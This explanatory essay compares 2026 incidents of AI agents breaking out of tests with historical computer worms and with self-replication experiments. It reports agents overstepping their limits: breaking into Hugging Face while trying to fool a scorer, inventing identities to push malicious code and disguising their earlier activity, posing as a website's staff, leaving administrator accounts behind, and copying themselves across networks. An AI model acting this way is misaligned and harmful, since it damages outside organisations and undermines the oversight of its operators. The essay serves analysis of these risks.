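| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
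| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service crash | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The crash in early July could have exposed the agents, as runaway copies had exposed the LiteLLM malware. Staff found signs of a serious intrusion, and their repairs happened to erase the message board. But they treated the problem as a breach of one service, and the agents set up a new board the day after the tests resumed.

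METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the new board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents' reasons began with the test. Some of its 898 tasks were impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other.

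Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would reject a flag unless the agent had obtained it in the intended way. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool the scorer. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI had never included such a check, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

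According to an earlier account in Fortune, the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR's explanation is better supported, because its investigators had the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI, and to read so much material they relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable.

Some agents read the board, described the attack as unethical in their reasoning, and left without taking part. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when a different agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

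The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and limited internal data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI said these steps came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". METR alone used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models for its investigation.

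### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

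The institute also made mistakes. In some prompts, it wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within the rules. It did not tell the agents to leave outside people alone, and nobody monitored the runs live. Three days after the agents' first such action, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Faulty prompts cannot fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because some agents took them even when they had the information they needed to solve the exercise properly. The model also seems to have mattered, since Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 percent). One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and these figures may exaggerate the difference.

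Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organization disclosed similar cases on the same day, and that some of the attempts succeeded.

### One contractor, four companies

Two days later, *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating a similar break-in by one of its models. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all reported hacking during tests that Irregular oversaw.

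In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said the company had not set up the isolation as intended and the models had not subverted any safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own research systems, where agents did get past the isolation, so his explanation presumably concerns a different OpenAI incident.

Lahav called the repair "very straightforward" and said it took less than a day. Anthropic's first incident dates from January, so finding the problem took much longer. A supplier's mistake can also recur at every customer. Many of the incidents at the four competing companies share one cause, so the companies are not fully independent sources of evidence about AI agents.

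### Two incidents in October

Individuals, not just large companies, can release AI agents carelessly. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes how ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for security flaws, began working outside its test environment while an independent researcher was testing it. It downloaded customer data from WorkOS, an American technology company, including names, phone numbers and details of sales and support conversations.

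The first confirmed access was on 25 October. WorkOS discovered it five days later, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a system, but the download was already complete. WorkOS had not adequately limited how many requests a visitor could send in succession. The researcher came forward, said it had been an accident, and reported deleting the data. WorkOS and an outside investigator confirmed from technical evidence that the tool had carried out the attack, but the claim that it was an accident rests largely on the researcher's word.

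Five days before the WorkOS intrusion began, Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested how AI agents respond to an impossible task. It asked roughly 40 agents for the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from a test that Epoch AI, another research organization, runs. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up. The agents probed Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and posed as its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents went back to the real one.

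Trajectory Labs said that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The impossible task was deliberate in this case, whereas OpenAI had included such tasks by accident. Trajectory Labs' mistake was to leave a real organization accessible to agents that had been told not to quit.

### Set-up, limits and the agent's choice of means

The incidents have three kinds of cause. One is faulty set-up, which is like an error in a worm's code because the test did not work as its operators intended. Another is a missing limit, like the lack of any cap on Slammer's speed. The third is the method the agent chose, which has no close counterpart in the earlier cases.

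| Operator | Faulty set-up | Missing limit | Agent's choice of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | Internet open by mistake | No list of permitted targets, no live monitoring | Published malware, attacked a company it knew was real |
| OpenAI | Impossible tasks, weak isolation | No safe way to give up, usual monitoring not applied | Broke into a company to study the scorer |
| UK institute | Some prompts implied no permitted solution | No rule against targeting outsiders, no live monitoring | Used false identities to promote malicious code |
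| Trajectory Labs | None reported | Real site within reach, orders never to stop | Posed as staff |

The table leaves out the Meta and Google cases, for which Lahav has explained only the set-up, and the WorkOS case, for which the cause of the escape has not yet been published.

In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had apparently mistaken the internet for part of the simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. It still thought proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it now also blamed the models for biased reasoning and recklessness.

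The change followed experiments with the record of the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to copies of the model, and the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1 percent of cases. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that its target might be real, but it was no less likely to act. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

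When Anthropic inserted a reminder to touch nothing outside the task, the model stopped at once in 90 percent of replays, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Code Red's date check, by contrast, applied every time a copy ran it, however long the worm had been running. An instruction to an agent can become less effective as the agent's own work accumulates, so important limits should also be built into the network, where the agent's reasoning cannot weaken them.

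These results come from simulated replays that other AI models graded, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. METR has agreed to investigate. The report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November is a separate one, about the use of AI in the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

OpenAI likewise concluded that its own incident was a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. But in later tests, the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

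### Neither a bug nor malice

A worm's author writes every step the worm can take. Slammer's author forgot to add 1 to a number, an error that readers can find in the code. Morris wrote the one-in-seven rule himself but misjudged what it would do. An AI agent's operators, by contrast, write down a goal and leave the steps to the agent. Mythos 5 worked competently over hundreds of steps toward something nobody had asked for. It looked for money to pay for a phone number without being told to, and no faulty line of code made it do so.

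This also makes testing harder. Someone reviewing the instructions for the UK exercise line by line would have found no mention of false identities. A fault such as an unreachable target would have limited a worm, which goes on to the next machine when its exploit fails, but it can push an agent toward outsiders because the agent looks for another way.

Malice does not explain these incidents either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise. OpenAI's agents researched ways to falsify their own records and the UK institute's agents invented people, but in each case the deception served the task.

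The behavior could be called a developer's mistake in training, since OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. But the behavior is a tendency of the whole model, so it can't be fixed by correcting a single instruction, as Code Red's seed could. Anthropic looked for a root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find a definitive one. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent. Training can apparently reduce the problem without removing it.

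Anthropic's word, "recklessness", fits better because it means accepting a risk of harm without wanting the harm. It does not settle who is responsible, however. Morris was liable for damage he had not intended because he had intended to enter the machines. The operators of these tests apparently did not intend their agents to enter outside systems, so the reasoning behind his conviction does not obviously apply to them.

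### Why none of them became an outbreak

Code from these tests ran on outside machines in more than one incident, but at Hugging Face the agents had to break in and run their commands themselves. The Mythos 5 package is the only reported case in which other people's computers downloaded an agent's code and ran it automatically, and that package could not copy itself.

The number of agents attacking Hugging Face grew quickly, but OpenAI had started all of them. Agents joined because they found the message board, and many dropped out on 12 July when their runs ended. No published account describes an agent moving its own model to an outside computer, though researchers have tried this in laboratory experiments. The operators could therefore stop the agents by shutting down their own machines, which no author of an internet worm has been able to do.

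Shutting down an agent does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had stored and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff had to end the runs, remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disable 311 software repositories where agents had left messages.

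## AI programs that copy themselves in experiments

Since 2024, researchers have built some AI programs that copy themselves, unlike the agents in the incidents of 2026. The test machines had weak defenses or none. One program from the University of Toronto spread to an average of 20 of 33 hosts in a week.

Such a program consists of a model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and a harness, an ordinary program that lets the model run commands and keeps track of its work. Most of the experiments used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A capable model usually needs a graphics processor (GPU) with a lot of memory, which most computers lack.

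### Copying without breaking in

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the first widely noticed claim that AI systems could copy themselves. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported this ability in two open-weight models with about 70 billion weights each, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. A follow-up by Xudong Pan and colleagues, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found it in 11 of 32 systems.

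The UK's AI Security Institute was more cautious, finding no credible threat of self-replication yet. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks, which covered obtaining computing resources, copying model weights, installing them and keeping the copy running. The models succeeded at many of these tasks.

The two groups tested different things. The Fudan models already had access to the machine that would hold the copy, so they did not have to break in. A program that can copy itself only to machines it already has access to cannot spread beyond them, although the first Fudan paper warned of "an uncontrolled population of AIs".

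### Palisade's test

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that added a break-in to the copying task. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, told each model to break into a test server, take the login details stored there, and install a working model on it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

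| Model | Runs without a refusal | Full control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 percent of runs, and two earlier versions succeeded in none. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate is thus a measure of how well it can install another model. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and counting these as failures lowers its success rate from 19 to 7 percent.

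In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B started on one rented computer and copied itself to three others in turn, across three continents. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. But a single chain is weak evidence of how often such chains would succeed. In staged tests with Qwen3.5-122B, 19 percent of runs succeeded against the first server, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent against the third. If each copy had only one try, the chance of reaching all three would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about 1 in 1,000. A copy that could keep trying would do better. With a 9 percent success rate, it would need about eleven attempts to make an average of one new copy, and an outbreak can sustain itself only if each copy makes at least one more on average.

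The servers were easy targets because each had one simple flaw and no defenses, and the researchers gave the agent their addresses. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have a suitable GPU and a flaw the model can exploit. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached". The models copied themselves because the researchers told them to. According to Air and colleagues, the UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests.

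### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let their program work out for itself how to move through a network. The program used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. The network had no internet connection and consisted of 33 virtual machines representing servers, office computers and small connected devices. The researchers planted at least one flaw in each machine and ran the experiment 15 times for seven days.

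The program examined each machine, identified a likely weakness, and wrote an attack for it, so repairing a single flaw would not have stopped the program. It also broke into machines through three flaws disclosed after the model's training, using published descriptions that the researchers had supplied. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their prompts to a machine that had one.

On average, the program gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts (70 percent) and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8 percent). The paper gives the correct percentage for copying but says that the program exploited 73.8 percent of the network. This is apparently a slip, since 73.8 percent matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of flaws the program identified correctly.

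The model identified the flaw in 82 percent of attempts but gained full control in only 44 percent. It usually failed because it had written faulty attack code. The worm still spread because other copies attacked the same machines again.

The number of infected hosts rose by about three a day at first and reached half of the network after about five days. The logistic equation predicts accelerating growth in this period. The network was so small that the copies may have run short of easy targets before growth could speed up. The experiment therefore gives no reliable doubling time for a larger network.

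The test network was also easier to attack than a real one, because every host had a flaw and could reach every other host, and none ran security software. In the main runs, the researchers supplied a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm did not have to install its own model. They tested that step separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

### Anthropic's television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which considered whether such a worm could live on cheap household devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes three experiments:

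- Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware.
- Fifteen Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each, together ran a model with 26 billion weights. They produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), or one every two and a half seconds.
- GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, worked its way through a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other.

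GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself, because its 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte. No other open-weight model that Anthropic tested could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. Breaking in was trivial because the researchers had left a way into every device. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the result as an "upper bound on real-world success".

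Anthropic showed that a very large model can spread a small one, and that a small model can set up its own software. It did not show that a small model can spread itself, but it projects that models with up to 30 billion weights could do this by the end of 2026. The projection extrapolates from past gains on a general index of AI ability, so it assumes that the trend will continue and that general ability carries over to this task.

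Even a capable small model would be slow on such devices. Anthropic estimates that setting up the 26-billion-weight model on a new group of boxes would take 71 to 150 hours. It chose the botnet Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices at its peak, as a comparison. That many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with 15 boxes per copy, but would have the combined computing power of only about 40 data-center GPUs.

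Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take one agent 6,300 years, even at 28 hours per device, Anthropic's estimated minimum for the smaller Qwen model. But the copies would work in parallel. At 71 to 150 hours per doubling, one copy would become about 131,000 after 17 doublings, or 50 to 106 days, if every attempt succeeded and nobody removed a copy.

### What critics said

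Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai that Anthropic cites, objected in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that splitting a model across several devices is "not full propagation". He said it is closer to a dropper, a small program that installs other code. His objection depends partly on how propagation is defined. A group of 15 devices that set up another complete group would have copied itself in any useful sense, but no group did this in the experiments.

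Bailey also pointed out that Mirai already ran on many kinds of devices, although a person had to adapt it to each one. An AI program could take over that work, but he did not think Anthropic had demonstrated this "in a compelling way". The test on nine types of hardware is some evidence that an AI program can adapt how it installs software, but not how it breaks in.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw signs of "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's report, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that the findings matched similar research but that nobody had independently verified them. He considered criminals who use AI a bigger threat at present. Anthropic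 itself called its estimate of speed and reach rough because it was based on one type of device and one botnet.

Others found the warning reasonable. Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, only somewhat later than Anthropic. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood of such an outbreak was unknown, "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

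A later experiment is relevant to another of Bailey's points, that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its own behavior the way some worms do. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, published in November 2026, a tiny model with about 1.2 million weights reproduces by training a successor. Each model carries a text that contains the training instructions. Its successor learns that same text and writes it out for the next generation, which inherits any mistakes. The models do not break into anything, and they can reproduce only inside a closed program that supplies everything else they need.

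### Errors that a copy could repair

An AI worm might repair an error that limits its spread, such as Code Red's fixed seed, without its author's help. Guan and colleagues saw agents rewrite their own code without being told to after a failed attack or a failed attempt to copy themselves. It is a plausible inference, but only an inference, that such a rewrite could fix an author's mistake and pass to later copies, because each copy sends its own code to the next host.

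An AI agent can fix an error only if it can observe the error's effects. Each copy of Slammer cycled through a fixed set of addresses, which an agent could notice by checking a list of the addresses it had tried. Witty missed a tenth of all addresses, but an agent on one host would have seen no sign of this.

Even rare repairs could matter. Suppose an error slows a worm without stopping it, 100 copies are running, and each has a 1 percent chance of fixing the error. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent, and the descendants of the repaired copy would soon outnumber the others. These figures are invented, and the Toronto model learned poorly from failure. It kept returning to approaches that had not worked, so the researchers added counters to the harness to make it move on.

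Errors that increase harm would probably last longer than errors that stop an agent from spreading. An agent trying to spread has a reason to fix whatever stops it, but no reason to fix an error that slows down a host computer unless the slowdown also gets in its way. Its repairs would then remove the errors that protect people and leave many of those that hurt them. None of these experiments tested this prediction.

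To avoid reinfecting machines, the Toronto worm's agents skipped any that already had a copy and reserved each target through a shared service before attacking it. If the service failed, several agents could attack one machine at once and leave several copies on it, as happened with the Morris worm.

An agent might also remove a limit that its author had included on purpose, such as an expiry date, because the limit would stop it from spreading. Some of the Toronto agents rewrote their code to get around security controls on the test machines. Because of this risk, Guan and colleagues had placed every containment measure outside the virtual machines, where the agents could not change it. The author of a worm on the open internet controls nothing outside the infected hosts and would have to put any limit in the worm itself.

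### Why testing reveals less

The same attack by the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. On one Toronto host with a recently disclosed flaw, 13 of 23 attempts gained full control. Earlier worms also made random choices, but only among options that a reader could list from the code.

Experiments have measured this variation, but its consequences for rare errors have to be inferred. Suppose a program does something seriously harmful in one run out of 1,000. Fifteen test runs, as many as in the Toronto experiment, would have a 1.5 percent chance of revealing it, and reaching a 95 percent chance would take about 3,000. If 10,000 copies each made one run on real hosts, about ten would cause the harm.

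### Speed, traffic and the missing off switch

In a post quoted by Freedom Bunker, Anthropic estimates a doubling time of days from the measured speed of the television boxes, compared with 8.5 seconds for Slammer. Palisade's chain needed less than an hour per copy on servers with data-center GPUs, so a worm of this kind is slow mainly because of the hardware it runs on.

Slow growth gives people time to respond. If the number of copies doubles every 71 to 150 hours, defenders would have to remove each copy within an average of four to nine days to stop the growth, compared with 13 minutes for Blaster. Companies may still be too slow, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for them to detect an intrusion. Owners of television boxes may never check for one.

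The network traffic could reveal the worm sooner. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet, and copying them would fill a 100-megabit connection for more than two and a half hours. Tom's Hardware expects such transfers to be very easy to detect. Air and colleagues are less sure, because companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size. These experiments have not tested either view against active monitoring.

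An error that amplifies a worm's harm could also easily occur in the code that handles transfers. In Palisade's test, many runs failed because a transfer timed out. A worm that restarted failed transfers without limit could keep a connection full for days and never produce a copy.

Anthropic warns that there would be no central point at which to shut such a worm down. Palisade demonstrated part of this, since most of its copies carried their own model weights and needed nothing from outside. If defenders shut down every machine running the model for Guan and colleagues' worm, the remaining copies could not plan an attack, so the researchers' claim that it would survive the loss of any subset of its hosts cannot be right. Only five of their 33 test hosts had been set up to represent machines with GPUs. In Anthropic's own test, switching off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have stopped the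 spread.

Administrators could block the few routes that the Morris worm and Slammer used, but an AI program could look for another. Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers with infected devices and limit them to a short list of safe websites, which would not depend on the route the program used. Engadget reports that this approach worked very well against Mirai.

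## Is careless release the likelier route to harm from AI agents?

Mistakes and omissions changed the outcome of worm outbreaks whose authors' aims ranged from useful work to sabotage. WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 worms that encrypted their victims' files, probably cost the most.

| Program | What the author wanted | Error or omission | Effect on harm | What ended or contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
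| Xerox PARC worm, about 1980 | Useful work on idle machines | Probably a corrupted copy that nothing checked | Enlarged | Stop packet |
| Morris worm, 1988 | Wide, unnoticed spread | Faulty reinfection check | Enlarged on each host, but shortened the outbreak | Repairs by administrators |
| Code Red, first version, 2001 | Wide spread | Same seeds on every server | Limited | A corrected version overtook it |
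| Code Red, second version, 2001 | A flood against the White House website | Target written as a fixed address | Limited | Built-in date, later patching |
| Slammer, 2003 | Spread, otherwise unknown | No rate limit | Enlarged | Filtering of one port |
| Blaster, 2003 | A botnet to attack Microsoft's update site | Guessed each host's Windows version | More crashes, fewer infections | Patching and blocking |
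| Welchia, 2003 | To patch computers | No adequate limit on traffic | Enlarged | Probably patching |
| Witty, 2004 | Destruction of data | Generator missed a tenth of addresses | Slightly limited | Few working hosts left to infect |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | Sabotage of centrifuges | No check that a host belonged to the plant, perhaps on purpose | Wider spread, little damage | Blocked servers and patches |
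| Mirai variant, 2016 | A botnet for hire | Crashed routers it could not infect | Enlarged | Filtering and new router software |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Ransom payments | Anyone could register its stop address | Limited | A researcher registered the address |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Damage in Ukraine | No effective limit to Ukraine | Enlarged | Main outbreak lasted two days |
| LiteLLM malware, 2026 | Stolen credentials | Startup file launched itself again | Crashed machines, but exposed the attack | PyPI's quarantine |

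Many of these errors also hurt the author by exposing the attack or crashing machines the author wanted to use, so an attacker has a reason to correct them. Someone whose program harms only strangers has less reason to correct its errors and may never hear about the harm.

### Frequency and total harm

Careless release means letting a program run on other people's systems without adequate testing, limits or a way to stop it. AI agents might be more likely to do harm in one of two other ways. Somebody could deliberately direct an agent to break in or do damage, or an agent could competently pursue a goal its operator never intended.

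"Likelier" can refer to how often each route leads to harm or to how much harm it does in total. The answers can differ, because

expected harm per year = incidents per year × average harm per incident

Suppose careless release causes 200 incidents a year that cost $100,000 each, while a deliberate attack happens once in 20 years and costs $10 billion. Careless incidents would be 4,000 times as frequent and cost $20 million a year, but deliberate attacks would cost an average of $500 million a year, 25 times as much.

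One incident can involve both careless release by the operator and an unintended goal pursued by the agent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for a purpose nobody had given them, and weak isolation let them do it. If either stronger isolation or a better-behaved model would have prevented the break-in, the harm can't sensibly be divided between the two causes. A clear case of an unintended goal would be an agent that did serious harm despite careful testing, firm limits and a working way to stop it. None of the 2026 incidents with a published cause is like that.

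### Why carelessness could be the common route

If many people can release agents, the least careful of them may account for most of the risk. Suppose 1,000 organizations run agents. Each year, 990 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, and the other ten each have a 1 in 20 chance. The careful organizations then cause an average of 0.099 accidents a year and the careless ones 0.5. The careless 1 percent cause 83 percent of the accidents, and halving the risk at the careful organizations would reduce the total by only 8 percent.

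Wider access to AI agents raises the risk of deliberate misuse as well as carelessness. If 1,000 people can run a capable agent, the few who want to do damage account for most of the deliberate attacks. The number of operators therefore does not by itself make carelessness a likelier cause of harm than misuse.

There are two better reasons to expect carelessness. It requires no motive, and it happens in organizations with the strongest models. Developers test new models before release, often with the filters off, while criminals usually have to use models that are already on sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, reports no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. But Mythos 5 published the malicious package that ran on 15 computers while working for a tester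 who meant no harm. This evidence comes from one company, which can report only the misuse it detects.

Commercial pressure may also make operators careless. Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, told Engadget that AI companies probably worry that their competitors are reckless, because they know each of them gains by releasing the best model first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that such races happen but consider them a familiar problem. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point to steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies neglected safety as long as other people bore the consequences. The races ended when regulation shifted those consequences to the companies. Their more recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, took the lead, while Cruise lost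 its license and was due to close.

Narayanan and Kapoor's car example depends on people being able to trace a crash to a manufacturer. They contrast cars with social media, where the cause of a harm is much harder to establish and where they think market pressure has arguably failed. Break-ins by agents can also be hard to trace. Two of the organizations that Claude entered learned of it only from Anthropic. An AI company that did not search its records, or did not tell anyone what it found, might face no consequences.

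### WannaCry and its accidental stop switch

The worms with the highest loss estimates came from people who meant to do harm. WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017, locked its victims' files, and demanded $300 to release them. Shearman & Sterling's *WannaCry Global Ransomware Attack* (2017) reports more than 300,000 affected computers in 150 countries and thousands of canceled operations and appointments in Britain's National Health Service. The worm used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had made public. According to Purdue cyberTAP, a university cybersecurity program, the American and British governments blamed North Korea.

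Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and stopped if it received an answer. Within hours of the outbreak, the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address, and copies that could reach it stopped spreading. Adaptive Security, a security company, describes the query as a way to detect a sandbox, an isolated system in which researchers examine malware. Some sandboxes answer every request, so an answer from a nonexistent site would have been a sign that somebody was studying the worm. Its creators apparently overlooked that anyone could register the address. As with the fixed address in Code Red, a small mistake let outsiders disarm the worm, though later variants got around this.

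*WannaCry* (2017), by Hutchins's employer, the security company Kryptos Logic, calls the usual figure of 200,000 infected systems conservative. The company's chief executive told Congress that one to two million systems may have been affected before the stop switch worked, according to Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported*. Computing's *There have been almost 1 billion WannaCry infections, and they're still growing* reports the company's view that the worm would have cost tens of billions of dollars without the switch. Nobody can check that estimate, because the damage did not happen, and the company had an interest in a large figure.

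Another mistake, a bug in the code that should have matched payments to computers, made the worm worse for its victims because the attackers could not tell who had paid. Adaptive Security puts the attackers' total takings at about $143,000.

Estimates of the victims' losses vary by a factor of eight:

- Johnson (2017), in *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack*, quotes a security company's figure of more than $1 billion for the first four days.
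- PYMNTS's *Everything You Need To Know About WannaCry* gives about $4 billion, from the risk-modeling company Cyence.
- Shearman & Sterling mention an upper figure of $8 billion in lost revenue.

Adaptive Security points out that Cyence's $4 billion figure came from an unpublished model. If the figure is roughly right, victims lost about $28,000 for every dollar the attackers received. A narrower estimate puts the cost to the health service in England at about £92 million, 78 percent of which was spent on restoring its computers after the attack.

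### NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017. The worm arrived as an update to MeDoc, tax software used by many Ukrainian businesses, according to *NotPetya (2017)* by CCDCOE, a cyber defense center linked to NATO. It looked like ransomware, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* notes that victims had no way to pay and recover their files. Its purpose was therefore probably destruction.

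Ukraine had 80 percent of the systems affected by NotPetya. Cyber Security Hub's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Costs Maersk At Least $200M* repeats a count of more than 12,500 machines there and says the worm reached 64 other countries by the end of the first day. In February 2018 the White House blamed Russia for the attack, describing it as part of an effort to destabilize Ukraine. According to Insurance Journal (2018), the statement also called the attack "reckless".

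Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the worm had infected Russian computers too. One victim was the Russian oil company Rosneft. This is weak evidence of innocence, because an author who cannot control where a worm spreads cannot keep it off allies' computers.

Six large foreign companies, including the drug maker Merck and the shipping company Maersk, reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion. A White House estimate put the worldwide total at $10 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a lower figure of $1.2 billion, which covers only losses that companies had reported by late 2017, when more reports were still coming in.

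NotPetya was both a deliberate attack and a careless release. Its creators meant to destroy data in Ukraine and either failed to confine the worm or did not care where it spread. Years earlier, Stuxnet's payload had checked for its target before acting. A similar check in NotPetya might have prevented most of the losses at foreign companies, but it would not have protected the Ukrainian victims.

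### How the losses compare

WannaCry's losses give a rough estimate of Slammer's. If WannaCry cost $4 billion and infected 200,000 computers, the average loss was $20,000 per computer. At that rate, the losses from Slammer's 75,000 known hosts would total $1.5 billion. If WannaCry instead infected two million computers, the average falls to $2,000 and Slammer's total to $150 million. Slammer left files intact, which suggests a lower cost per host, but it also cut off many people whose own computers were never infected.

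| Worm | Author's aim | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Destruction in Ukraine | $1.2 billion to $10 billion |
| WannaCry | Ransom | $1 billion to $8 billion |
| Code Red and Code Red II | Spread, and for Code Red a flood against one website | $2.6 billion |
| Slammer | Unknown beyond spreading | $150 million to $1.5 billion, by the calculation above |

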